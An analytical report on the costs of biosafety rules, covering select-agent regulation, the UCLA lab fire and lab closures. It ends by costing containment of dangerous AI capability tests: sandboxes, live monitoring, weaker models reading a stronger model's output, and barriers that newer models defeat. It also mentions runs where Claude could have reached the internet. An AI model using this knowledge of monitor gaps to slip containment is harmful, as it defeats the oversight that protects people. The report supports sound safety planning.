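CDC spreads one-off spending, such as new locks, over several years in its yearly figures. This explains part of the gap between $153,000 and the universities' first-year bills.

CDC gave other reasons for not raising its estimate. The $4 million bill came from a state university system with ten schools. If five or six of them shared it, each would pay $670,000 to $800,000, close to CDC's figure for a model facility. Another university expected to pay more than $1 million. CDC said this was 40 percent above its model, so the model must have assumed about $710,000. CDC kept its estimate because the university had sent no details to check.

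That is a fair reply to the $4 million figure but a weaker one to the others. One university estimated that security improvements for a single BSL-3 laboratory would cost $400,000, not counting its other select agent laboratories. Another expected to pay $300,000 for card readers, alarms and cameras, plus record-keeping and other staff costs. CDC found that these sums fell within its range, but they left out some of the universities' costs. The universities also had a reason to estimate high, since several were asking for grants to cover the cost.

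The estimated national total fell from $41 million to $16 million mainly because CDC had overestimated how many institutions, people and shipments the rules would affect. Easier requirements accounted for hardly any of the fall. The 2005 figure also drew on what registered institutions had spent, so it is the better estimate of the direct cost.

The $153,000 probably describes a university with a sizeable programme rather than an average institution. At that price, $16 million would pay for only about 105 institutions, while Morse counts more than 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, including those handling animal and plant diseases. A hospital that keeps one listed toxin in a freezer would pay much less. After two decades of inflation, $153,000 is very roughly $270,000 in 2026 money.

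This cost is a heavier burden for smaller research programmes. Using hypothetical budgets, $153,000 is 1.5 percent of spending for an institution that spends $10 million a year on select agent research, nearly 8 percent for one that spends $2 million, and 31 percent for one with a single $500,000 project. The cost of on-call staff is similarly harder for small AI evaluators to absorb.

Universities told CDC that limits on what they could charge to federal grants might keep them from recovering compliance costs. Morse cites a 2004–2005 Sandia National Laboratories survey in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades. Paying for upgrades this way leaves less money for research, even if the university's accounts show no extra spending.

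### Staff time

Small changes in a rule's wording can change how many hours compliance takes. The interim rule required laboratories to inspect every package entering or leaving a select agent area. If a laboratory handled 40 packages a day and each inspection took three minutes, the inspections would take two hours a day, or about 500 hours over a working year. Commenters called the requirement impractical, and in 2005 CDC limited it to suspicious packages.

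CDC made other similar concessions. It dropped the requirement to record when each person left a restricted area, but still required a record of entries. It also clarified that the inventory covered agents in long-term storage, after scientists pointed out that nobody can keep a running count of multiplying bacteria. But CDC also added a yearly test of each laboratory's security, biosafety and emergency plans.

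By the end of 2012 the programme had approved 13,171 people after background checks, an average of at most 33 per registered facility. If each spent 20 hours a year on checks, training and forms, this work would take 660 hours a year at a facility with 33 people, about a third of one full-time job. Escorting takes more time, because anyone without clearance, including a repair technician or a visiting colleague, needs a cleared person alongside wherever the agents are accessible.

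Some government laboratories add their own requirements. The US Army's "biosurety" programme, for example, includes stricter checks on people's reliability. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012) describes how these requirements add to the select agent rules and the federal oversight of genetic engineering. GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated what the personnel reliability programmes cost or whether they worked.

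### Revisions since 2005

The 2005 rule applied the same controls to every listed agent, from toxins that could poison a few people to smallpox-like threats. After scientific advisers objected, a presidential order in 2010 required the agencies to separate out the most dangerous agents. A federal panel chose 13 for what became Tier 1, including the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague.

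CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added the tiers to the regulations. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents now need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, an occupational health programme, and ongoing checks of staff suitability. They must also brief staff on insider threats every year and determine how long an armed or other response force would take to arrive. Laboratories that hold only non-Tier 1 agents avoid these extra costs.

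The latest revision is only partly complete. In January 2024, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed changes to both the list and the requirements. CDC's final rule that December updated the list, effective 16 January 2025, and left the other changes to a separate rule. The December rule therefore mostly affects how many laboratories pay for compliance, rather than how much each one pays.

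### Fewer papers for each dollar

None of these estimates accounts for slower research. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues tried to measure the slowdown by counting papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover and that commonly causes hospital infections. They excluded papers that the rules would not have affected, such as review articles, and took funding totals from two databases of US research grants.

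*NEWS SCAN* (2010), from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gives the main results. The last two columns are calculated by dividing those results.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
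| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become perhaps two to five times as expensive. That range takes no account of the control, whose cost per paper also rose, by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by the control's rise gives

anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7

Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5

Relative to papers on an unregulated organism, anthrax papers became nearly four times as expensive and Ebola papers about one and a half times as expensive. If the 3 was rounded from a value between 2.5 and 3.5, the anthrax factor lies between 3.2 and 4.4.

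By most other measures, the field grew. Researchers published more papers each year, more organisations took part, and, despite some fears, work did not concentrate in a few privileged institutions. Military laboratories collaborated more. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left, a pattern absent from the control. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The laws did not stop research from growing, but they may have made it grow less than the funding should have allowed.

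### Could the new money explain it?

Biodefense funding rose sharply at the same time as the rules arrived. NIAID (2005), replying to critics of its spending, reported a biodefense budget of $33 million in 2000, $42 million in 2001 and $187 million in 2002. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* put the 2003 budget at $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion. It gave $270 million for 2002, presumably because it counted differently, but on either count the budget grew at least fivefold in one year. NIAID's other research grew by about 8 percent in 2002, so a control organism like *Klebsiella* had no comparable increase. The control can account for inflation and the rising cost of science, but not for the extra funding in the fields being studied.

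A surge in funding lowers papers per dollar even if no rule changes, because papers come years after the grants that pay for them. A hypothetical field always yields 10 papers per million dollars, three years after the money arrives. On $5 million a year, it publishes 50 papers a year. If its budget jumps to $50 million a year, it still publishes 50 papers a year for three years, then 500 a year. Over the first six years after the jump, it publishes 1,650 papers on $300 million, or 5.5 per million, although each grant still yields 10 per million.

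Additional funding also tends to produce less research per dollar than existing funding. The best-prepared groups probably already had grants, and newcomers need time to train staff and equip laboratories. If papers in a field grew only with the square root of its funding, a tenfold increase in funding would raise the number of papers 3.2 times and cut papers per dollar by the same factor. That drop would account for most of the anthrax result even if the rules had no effect.

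Some of the money could not have produced papers quickly. None of the 15 university laboratories that NIAID funded in 2003 and 2005 was operating in January 2007, according to GAO. If Dias and colleagues' databases included any of those construction grants, the study counted millions of dollars for buildings where nobody had yet done an experiment. Morse adds that it did not consider what kind of research the money bought, or the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal studies at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Universities were also making scientists draw more of their salaries from grants, which should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, but a shift towards animal studies of vaccines and drugs would mainly affect biodefense.

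Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers. An immunology grant might support a paper on anthrax, and an anthrax grant might lead to a paper that never mentions anthrax.

The direct cost of compliance is certainly too small to explain the fall. CDC's figure of $16 million a year is about 1 percent of the $1.5 billion that NIAID had for biodefense in 2003, and even the abandoned estimate of $41 million is less than 3 percent. To explain the fall that remains after adjusting for the control, the rules would have had to eliminate about a third of the output expected from Ebola funding and nearly three-quarters of that expected from anthrax funding. The comparison is loose, because not all biodefense money went to select agents and other bodies funded them too. But if the rules did cause most of the fall, they did so almost entirely by wasting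 scientists' time rather than through direct spending on security and paperwork.

Some evidence suggests that the rules wasted researchers' time. When Dias and colleagues interviewed researchers by telephone, nearly all complained about paperwork, and they described exchanging organisms as much slower and more tedious, especially with foreign partners. In the Sandia survey, more than 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found similar complaints about time, money and inventories. These answers show that the rules hindered research, but none of the studies measured how many experiments the delays prevented. Even so, in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

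The fall was much larger for anthrax than for Ebola, which can be explained in two ways. Both pathogens came under the same rules, so if the rules were the main cause, one might expect similar falls. The surge in spending fits the difference better, because the anthrax letters prompted it. But Ebola researchers already worked at BSL-4, behind heavy security, and may have had less to add, while many anthrax laboratories were starting from ordinary locks. On that reading, the larger fall for anthrax reflects a larger additional cost of complying with the rules.

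The surge and the change in the kind of research probably explain more of the lost productivity than the rules do. The rules very likely explain some of it, but the study can't show how much, so it would be a mistake to treat "two to five times" as the effect of compliance.

A better test would use agents whose legal status changed at other times. The government added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus to the list in 2005 and the SARS coronavirus in 2013, years after the 2003 outbreak had drawn money to SARS research. If papers per dollar fell soon after each listing while funding held steady, the rules would be the likely cause. German research on the same pathogens could serve as another comparison, because Germany introduced no new biosecurity legislation after 2001 and continued to rely on its older biosafety laws.

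### Research that nobody started

The $16 million total excludes about 200 institutions that transferred or destroyed their select agents instead of registering. Counting only the laboratories that comply can make a harsh rule look cheap. If 100 laboratories each pay $150,000, the total is $15 million. If a stricter rule raises the cost to $200,000 each and 40 laboratories drop out, the total falls to $12 million.

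CDC rejected this objection. It believed most of the 200 had left for harmless reasons: some scientists had finished their projects, some universities had moved the work to fewer sites, and some hospitals had used the agents only for quality checks and could substitute others. Where a university did abandon a line of research, CDC expected another to take it up. One commenter argued that lost research and other indirect effects would push the total far beyond $100 million a year. CDC disagreed but declined to estimate those effects, saying any number would be highly speculative.

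Its reasoning works well enough for research that can move, but poorly for material that exists in only one place, such as a collection of microbes gathered over a career. Some scientists have suggested that curators destroyed many collections rather than register them. Morse replies that the programme worked hard to find new homes for unwanted cultures, and that some collections were short of money before the rules took effect. No one has counted how many collections were lost or established why.

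Some compliance costs are staff time that no one charges to the rules. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) explains that most universities leave questions about research that others could misuse to their biosafety committees and to journal editors. The hours spent on these reviews are a cost of handling dangerous knowledge, but the select agent estimates don't include them. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) uses past cases to analyse the opportunity costs of US biosecurity policy, meaning the research and other benefits given up because of it. These cases are useful because CDC did not quantify lost research.

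One such case was a study of valley fever, a lung disease caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*, which was then a select agent. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* describes how John Galgiani, director of a valley fever centre at the University of Arizona, was trying to find out why the disease had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. He needed strains from sick patients, but the laboratories that had once supplied them found the new rules so burdensome that they destroyed the samples, and his project stopped. Another university could not easily have taken over the work, because it would have needed the same samples.

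In 2005 CDC kept the fungus on the list, noting that it spreads easily through the air and that no vaccine existed. Morse's list of select agents, published ten years later, no longer included it. The laboratories that destroyed their samples had avoided most of the cost of compliance, and none of CDC's totals include the cost to Galgiani's project.

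## Did stricter safety after laboratory accidents slow research?

The best study of this question found little effect. After a fatal laboratory fire in 2008, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tightened safety rules for its chemists. Their output of papers then fell by about 3 percent relative to that of laboratories the rules barely affected. This decline is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data can't rule out a decline as large as 14 percent.

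Laboratories that had to close lost far more time. The US Army's infectious disease institute waited 36 weeks for full permission to resume its work, and another federal laboratory on the same base did little research for most of a year.

### The UCLA fire

On 29 December 2008, research assistant Sheharbano Sangji was transferring a highly flammable chemical in Patrick Harran's organic chemistry laboratory at UCLA when the plunger came out of her syringe. The chemical burst into flames and set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died 18 days later. State investigators found that she had not received adequate training, and that the university's safety office knew researchers routinely worked without protective clothing.

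Within 30 days, a team of experts had inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in UCLA's chemistry department. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. Inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012, and from 2010 some were unannounced. Laboratories also had to write down how they would handle, store and dispose of hazardous chemicals, eventually about 1,000 of them. In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university, which settled in July 2012 by accepting safety measures on all its campuses.

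Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, used these events to test whether safety work reduces research output. They identified 592 University of California chemistry laboratories, leaving out Harran's, and hired chemistry PhD students to classify each as "wet" or "dry". The 512 wet laboratories did experiments with chemicals or biological materials, so the new rules applied to them. The 80 dry laboratories did theory and computation and had little to change. They measured output by the number of journal articles each laboratory published per year from 2004 to 2017.

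The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the dry laboratories' output from the change in the wet laboratories' output. Dry laboratories published about 6.3 papers a year before the fire and 9.2 afterwards. Wet laboratories had been publishing 0.3 fewer than dry ones, so without the reforms they would have been expected to publish about 8.9. They published an estimated 0.28 fewer than that, which is the 3 percent fall. The estimate also adjusts for each laboratory's usual output, its recent publications and how long its head had worked at the university.

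### How sure is the 3 percent?

The estimate has a standard error of 0.49 papers a year, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.24 papers a year (14 percent) to a gain of 0.68 (8 percent). The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 15 percent or larger. It is therefore good evidence against safety rules drastically reducing research output, but weak evidence about whether they reduce it moderately.

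Galasso and colleagues contrast their 3 percent estimate with the 15 percent fall that another study found after laboratories unexpectedly lost equipment. The interval around their estimate extends almost to 15 percent, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears.

At UCLA, where the reforms came first, the estimated effect is almost exactly zero. But the margin of error is about two papers a year in either direction, on an average of 7.7, so the estimate doesn't rule out a sizable drop in output. Galasso and colleagues also found no effect at US universities outside the University of California system. That estimate is precise, but those universities had a weaker reason to change their rules, so it is weaker evidence on whether strict rules slow research.

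Two features of the study's design could hide a loss of output. The study counts every year after 2008 as a year of stricter rules, but the University of California's Davis campus did not greatly increase training and inspections until after the 2012 settlement. Including those earlier years dilutes any effect. The adjustment for recent publications could also hide a loss. If a laboratory's output fell in 2010, its three-year total would be lower at the start of 2011, which would reduce its predicted output for that year.

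Extra research funding for wet laboratories could also have hidden a slowdown by offsetting the cost of safety. Galasso and colleagues had no funding data for individual laboratories, but they found that US research funding after 2009 grew faster for computer science than for chemistry. That difference should have helped the dry laboratories and made a slowdown in the wet ones easier to see.

The yearly estimates dip slightly from 2012 to 2015, then recover. None of them differs significantly from zero, but this is the pattern one would expect if new rules slow research most while people are learning them. UCLA's safety office also made compliance easier over time by simplifying forms and making inspections more efficient.

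A small effect on output could have two explanations, which Galasso and colleagues set out in a simple model. A laboratory head divides effort between research, *r*, and safety, *s*, and the best choice of research effort is

r = 1 − ρs.

The term ρ measures how much safety work interferes with research. It is positive if training and paperwork take time from experiments, and negative if a safer laboratory has fewer interruptions and attracts better staff. If ρ is 0.15, doubling safety effort from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers research effort from 0.97 to 0.94, or about 3 percent. If ρ is zero, either safety and research don't affect each other or the good and bad effects cancel out. Galasso and colleagues favour the second explanation but can't rule out the first.

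### Costs that a count of papers leaves out

Stricter safety can take time and money even when a laboratory publishes as much as before. Researchers may work longer hours, and the university may hire more inspectors. UCLA took over the cost of protective equipment and paid for digital tools that recorded training and chemical purchases. This spending would reduce the number of papers only if it took money from research.

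The extra training alone took a noticeable amount of time. If each attendance lasted two hours (an invented figure), the increase in attendance between 2007 and 2012 added about 37,000 hours of training a year, or roughly 20 full-time jobs. Across a campus with thousands of researchers, that is a few hours each, too little to expect a visible effect in publication records.

The study also can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of the fear that came with them. Safety officers told Galasso and colleagues that the fire had "terrified" many laboratory heads, who saw that it could have happened to them. Harran also faced up to four and a half years in prison before he reached a settlement in 2014. Some laboratory heads would have become more careful even without new rules. The 3 percent is therefore the combined effect of the rules, fear and the university's help with compliance.

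### Fewer flammable chemicals

Stricter safety changed what some chemists worked with. Galasso and colleagues checked the chemicals mentioned in UCLA papers against an official hazard classification. Across all wet laboratories, however, the number of papers that mentioned dangerous substances did not change significantly.

The change came in the laboratories that had used dangerous substances most. Among 42 UCLA wet laboratories active throughout the period, the number of papers involving dangerous chemicals fell by about 1.2 a year in the eight most hazardous, relative to the other 34. Most of that fall, about one paper a year, involved flammable chemicals like the one that killed Sangji. The eight laboratories' total output did not fall significantly.

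These laboratories also became about 17 percentage points less likely to use a dangerous compound new to UCLA in a given year, a drop of roughly 40 percent of the average. Their use of unfamiliar but safe compounds did not fall. Galasso and colleagues used a language model to compare the summaries of papers published before and after the fire. The research as a whole kept to much the same subjects, but the papers that relied most on dangerous chemicals became more like the laboratories' earlier work.

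A chemist who repeats a familiar reaction instead of trying a risky new one may discover less but still publish, so a count of papers would miss this kind of loss. However, some of the abandoned experiments may have been poor bets that a careful chemist would never have tried.

Eight laboratories are a small group, and Galasso and colleagues picked them because their use of dangerous chemicals had been unusually high. Such figures tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing else changes, which probably explains part of the decline. But it doesn't explain why the use of flammable chemicals recovered after 2015. That recovery fits better with a temporary reaction to the fire and the court case.

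### Laboratories that had to stop

Records of laboratory closures include dates, official letters and lists of faults, but hardly any measurements of lost research.

| Laboratory | What stopped | For how long | Research affected | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 2014 | Two laboratories, and shipments from all high-containment laboratories | Varied by laboratory | Work that depended on shared samples | A safety review of each laboratory |
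| US Army institute, 2019 | Work with select agents | 253 days until full restoration | Possibly a $22 million antibody project | CDC and Army approval |
| Integrated Research Facility, 2025 | All research | Less than 11 months officially, longer in practice | Studies of at least three viruses | A corrected "safety culture" |

The CDC runs laboratories and also regulates those run by others. In June 2014 it disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax samples without making sure the bacteria were dead, potentially exposing dozens of its staff, though nobody fell ill. The following month it disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a fairly harmless bird flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to another government laboratory.

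CDC closed both laboratories and stopped all its high-containment laboratories from sending biological material elsewhere. It then lifted the ban one laboratory at a time, after reviewing how each one inactivated and transferred dangerous material. The ban was much narrower than a full closure, because scientists could continue experiments that used only material they already had. It would have slowed research most where another laboratory was waiting for a sample.

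### The Army institute in 2019

Five years later, CDC suspended the right of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to work with select agents. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019) dates the suspension to 18 July. The order covered work at biosafety levels 3 and 4. According to Mongilio (2020), it followed an inspection and two containment breaches that the institute had reported.

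The trouble had begun 14 months earlier, in May 2018, when a steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater failed and the institute switched to chemical treatment. According to Research Professional News, staff did not follow the replacement procedures properly. Inspectors also found that the institute had neglected regular recertification training for people in its containment laboratories, Fox News reported.

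To reopen, the institute had to meet biosafety benchmarks and convince both CDC and the Army that it could do so consistently. CDC allowed limited work to resume in November 2019. After another visit, it restored the full registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, according to the U.S. Army. That was 253 days after the suspension.

The amount of research the institute lost is much less clear. It was one of several partners in a project to develop antibody treatments for four lethal viruses, which had received $22 million that April. The Frederick News-Post's *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear* could not establish how the closure would affect that work. If the institute had a quarter of the money, spread evenly over five years, its share for 36 weeks would be about $760,000. The quarter share and the five years are invented for illustration. Not all of that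 amount would be lost if the partners could do other parts of the project first.

The Army says the closure never affected its research on the new coronavirus. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) describes a hold on some of the institute's money around the same time, but this shouldn't be counted as an effect of the closure because it came from a separate financial dispute.

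The institute had stopped work before, in February 2009, when its commander suspended research on select agents because the records did not match the stock (Federation of American Scientists, *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*). The count that followed found more than 9,000 vials that were not in the database. Keeping the records up to date would have taken staff time every week, but it would not have stopped everyone's experiments at once.

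### The Integrated Research Facility in 2025

The Integrated Research Facility, also at Fort Detrick, belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It is one of the few places in the world that can take medical scans of animals infected with the most dangerous viruses. The US health department halted research there on 29 April 2025 in what it called a "safety stand-down". *Elfreth joins Maryland delegation demanding answers*, from Representative Elfreth's office, reports that misconduct by contract staff had undermined safety procedures and triggered the halt.

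The incident happened on 10 March, seven weeks before the halt. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) reports an earlier incident in November and an official's allegation that the facility was slow to report the March one. These claims came from the department that ordered the closure.

The halt ended studies of Lassa fever, the COVID-19 virus and eastern equine encephalitis, a brain infection spread by mosquitoes, according to Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab*. Stopping such work can waste more time than the closure lasts, because scientists who have to abandon a 12-week animal study in week 10 also lose those ten weeks and need new animals.

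The department said the pause would last until it could "correct the safety culture at this facility". This condition is harder to plan for than the Army institute's benchmarks. A laboratory can show that a repaired wastewater system works, but there is no agreed test for whether a safety culture has been corrected.

The halt had officially ended by 18 March 2026, but members of Congress still had to ask when it had ended. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), they also asked which studies had been harmed, what had happened to the animals, and when the facility would be fully operational. That month, the local radio station WFMD described the laboratory as largely inactive.

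Some work was still awaiting approval when a biosafety committee at NIH met in June, 400 days after the halt. The minutes (2026) record that the committee approved several projects on Ebola and other viruses at biosafety level 4, subject to a further review required by a presidential order. The minutes also record that the facility could not yet do animal work at level 3.

The facility had 168 staff before it closed. If none of them had done any useful work between the halt and the letter, the loss would be about 150 person-years of work. The true figure must be lower, because some people would have written up old results or maintained the building, and others probably found new jobs.

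Safety accounted for only part of the delay. In the same period, NIH moved the facility to a different division, and its parent institute reportedly made biodefense a lower priority. A laboratory that might have reopened in six months under its old management could have stayed closed for longer because its managers no longer wanted the same research. The closure may also have made the reorganisation easier.

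### What laboratory workers report

Closures are rare, and many smaller accidents leave no official record. In January 2010 an explosion badly injured a graduate student at Texas Tech University. He and another student had made about 10 grams of an explosive compound, although their research group's informal limit was 0.1 grams. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the group had had earlier incidents that the university never formally recorded or learned from. It also found that some professors saw safety inspections as an intrusion on their academic freedom. The board had gathered reports of 120 accidents at US university laboratories since 2001, and could not say how many others had gone unreported.

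The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), an expert committee's review rather than a survey, examines why safety problems persist in university chemistry. It considers the pressure to publish, professors' power over junior researchers, and how people can report problems. In a passage that Galasso and colleagues quote, the committee complains that laboratory heads often reinforce the attitude that safety practices are "time-wasting inhibitions to research productivity".

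About 2,400 scientists answered the largest survey on the subject, which *Nature* and UCLA published in 2013. One-fifth of respondents said that safety rules had reduced their productivity, and the most common obstacle to better safety was "time and hassle factors". Thirty percent had seen an injury serious enough to need a medical professional, and more than a quarter of the junior researchers had been injured and not reported it to their supervisor.

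Time pressure also shows in how people staff their experiments. In a 2010 survey by the American Chemical Society, 70.5 percent of faculty and 52.1 percent of graduate students said they worked alone in the laboratory often or occasionally. Galasso and colleagues report that industry forbids this. Schröder and colleagues (2016) likewise found weaker safety habits among university researchers than among those in government or industry. A rule against working alone would be one of the more demanding reforms for a university, because a second person must be there even with nothing to do.

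Surveys can show which rules people find burdensome and whether they hide accidents, but they are much worse at measuring how much productivity is lost. A scientist who says that rules reduced her productivity might have lost an hour a month or a day a week. If the fifth of respondents who complained had each lost 15 percent of their output and nobody else had lost anything, the average loss would be 3 percent, the same as the UCLA estimate. If they had each lost 50 percent, the survey answers would be the same, but the average loss would be 10 percent.

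Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *New Report Finds Laboratory Safety Culture Directly Boosts Worker Productivity*, Gaulin reports that 92 percent of workers in a 2026 survey believed a safer workplace made them more productive. The company behind the survey, EcoOnline, sells safety software. Neither this survey nor the *Nature* survey measured anyone's output, and the 92 percent is compatible with the one-fifth in *Nature*, since people can want a safe workplace and still resent the paperwork.

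Unreported accidents also make it hard to tell whether safety spending works. Suppose a university has 100 accidents a year and staff report 60 of them. A reform cuts accidents to 80 but also makes staff more willing to come forward, so they report 72. The official count has then risen by a fifth, even though there were a fifth fewer accidents.

### Does routine safety work cost less than closure?

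A laboratory that loses 3 percent of its output every year would take 23 years to lose as much as one that stops completely for 253 days. Even at 14 percent a year, the worst end of the UCLA range, it would take five years.

There is less evidence on how much research was lost. Nobody has estimated how many more papers the Army institute or the Integrated Research Facility would otherwise have published, and researchers who can't do experiments can still analyse data and write. The closest available evidence is the 15 percent fall after a sudden loss of equipment. That is five times the UCLA estimate, which supports the distinction, but the UCLA figure is uncertain enough that the real difference could be much smaller.

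Evidence from other industries is mixed. Galasso and colleagues cite a study in which randomly assigned government inspections had no significant effect on firms' productivity. Random assignment makes that result more trustworthy than most. They also cite a study of coal mines in which productivity fell 11 percent as safety improved after disasters. Routine safety work can evidently reduce productivity when it changes how people do their main job, and not just how often they train or fill in forms.

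The UCLA reforms consisted mostly of training, inspections, paperwork and protective clothing, and did not require sealed rooms or background checks. The select agent rules were more demanding, and research output per dollar of funding seemed to fall much more for those pathogens, although a surge in funding probably explains much of that. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that training and inspections do little to slow chemistry research, but that conclusion does not extend to high containment.

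Neglecting routine safety work can lead to stoppages that delay research. The Army institute lost 36 weeks partly because it had not kept up recertification training or followed its wastewater procedures. Similarly, AISI halted its riskiest cyber tests for nine weeks in 2026 after it had put off reviewing its policy on internet access.

A laboratory can compare the two costs by asking how much less likely routine work would have to make a closure. If the work costs 3 percent of output a year, and a closure would cost 69 percent of one year's output (253 days), then

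required fall in the yearly chance of closure = 0.03 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 4.3 percentage points.

A laboratory with a 10 percent chance of closure each year would lose less research overall if routine safety work cut that chance to below 6 percent. If the work reduced output by 14 percent, it would have to cut the chance by 20 percentage points, which is impossible for a laboratory that starts at 10 percent. This calculation covers only lost research, so a rule that reduces output overall could still be worth having for the injuries it prevents.

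## What would stronger containment cost a lab in time and money?

A leading developer that sealed its dangerous capability tests and monitored them live would pay roughly $8 million in the first year if no release had to wait, and roughly $30 million if one release slipped by three days. A 20-person evaluator would pay a little under $400,000, a much heavier burden because it comes to a tenth of its payroll. Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the range around each figure is wide. The formula is

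cost = one-off engineering + monitoring share × inference spending + review staff + days of delay × value of a day.

Inference means running a trained model, so inference spending here is the computing bill for the tests. Monitoring and review staff cost money every year, while the costs of engineering and delay fall mostly in the year when a lab adds the containment. The formula leaves out lost information because nobody has measured it.

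### What carries over from biology

The comparison with laboratories works best for routine procedures. Checking a sandbox before each run is similar to inspecting a chemistry laboratory, and both mainly take people's time. The UCLA estimate of a 3 percent fall in output is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guess at how much output an evaluator would lose to training and inspections. For a staff of 20, 3 percent is about seven staff-months a year.

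AI evaluators can face closures too. An evaluator that loses access to a developer's models after an accident has to wait for someone else's approval to restart, as the US Army's institute did for 36 weeks. AISI's nine-week pause is the closest AI example, but AISI largely decided for itself when to restart.

The cost of building a BSL-4 laboratory is a poor guide to the cost of building a sandbox, because a sandbox can be copied for almost nothing, while a second laboratory costs nearly as much as the first. If ten evaluators split $1 million of engineering equally, each pays $100,000 plus the cost of installing the sandbox, but they also share any flaws in it.

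Software barriers also become obsolete much faster than biocontainment buildings, because each new model may defeat a barrier that held the last one. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved a cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A $1 million barrier costs about $33,000 a year if it lasts 30 years, ignoring interest, and $500,000 a year if it lasts two. The two-year lifespan is an assumption, and it may be too long at the present pace of AI progress.

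### Three packages

The cheapest package, checks and limits, uses only the systems a tester already has. Staff confirm before each evaluation that the network is closed where it should be, check that every task has a permitted solution, and state the limits in the prompt. Anthropic asks testers to phrase those limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

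The sealed package adds a hardened sandbox with no internet connection, live monitoring, and people who can stop a run. An outside evaluator may have to monitor the model differently than its developer does. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. An evaluator that reaches the model only through its public interface can't see that activity, so it has to pay for another model to read the text or rely on fixed rules.

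The full set of measures adds separate hardware, offline copies of the tools and pages an agent needs, and continual tests in which the newest models attack the barriers. OpenAI is investing in automating these tests, which would otherwise take a lot of staff time.

### What staff cost

Anthropic's spring security drive is the only large effort with a published head count. If all 150 engineers stayed for two and a half months, and each cost an assumed $500,000 a year, the calculation is

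150 engineers × 2.5 months = 375 engineer-months

375 ÷ 12 = 31.25 engineer-years

31.25 × $500,000 = $15.6 million.

This is an upper bound on what the drive spent on containing models, because the drive covered the whole company's security. Anthropic lists results such as services that verify each other's identity and fewer accounts with standing access to customer data, which a lab would want even if it never ran a dangerous test. If half the time went to containment, containment would have cost $7.8 million. The bound leaves out the researchers who took part, and OpenAI's rebuilding of its research environments may well have taken more.

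The assumed salary may also be too low. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost $107,000 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 375 engineer-months cost $40 million. But 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, gives a head count of 5,300 and puts stock awards at $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion. The remaining $0.6 billion comes to about $450,000 per person per year, so $500,000 is a reasonable figure for cash costs and $1.28 million for cash and stock together. Both are averages over all employees, and security engineers may earn more.

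The estimate for the small evaluator uses the same $100 an hour as earlier, so a 160-hour month costs $16,000. Hiring engineers away from a frontier lab would cost several times that.

### What the tests cost to run

The estimate is based on 2,000 runs a year for the evaluator and 150,000 for the developer. The developer's figure is the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, rounded up, on the assumption that they all took place within one year. Inference would cost the evaluator $20,000 a year at $10 a run, $100,000 at $50 and $900,000 at $450. At the same prices, it would cost the developer $1.5 million, $7.5 million and $67.5 million.

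OpenAI's 20 percent is the middle figure for monitoring. A careful evaluator might manage with 5 percent by using a cheaper model as the monitor. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens written and Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read. Having Sonnet read all of Fable's output once would therefore add 4 percent to the cost of that output. Monitoring would cost more if Sonnet also read every tool's output or reread earlier steps, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing. The high figure, 65 percent, applies if much of the agent's work goes to an expensive reviewer.

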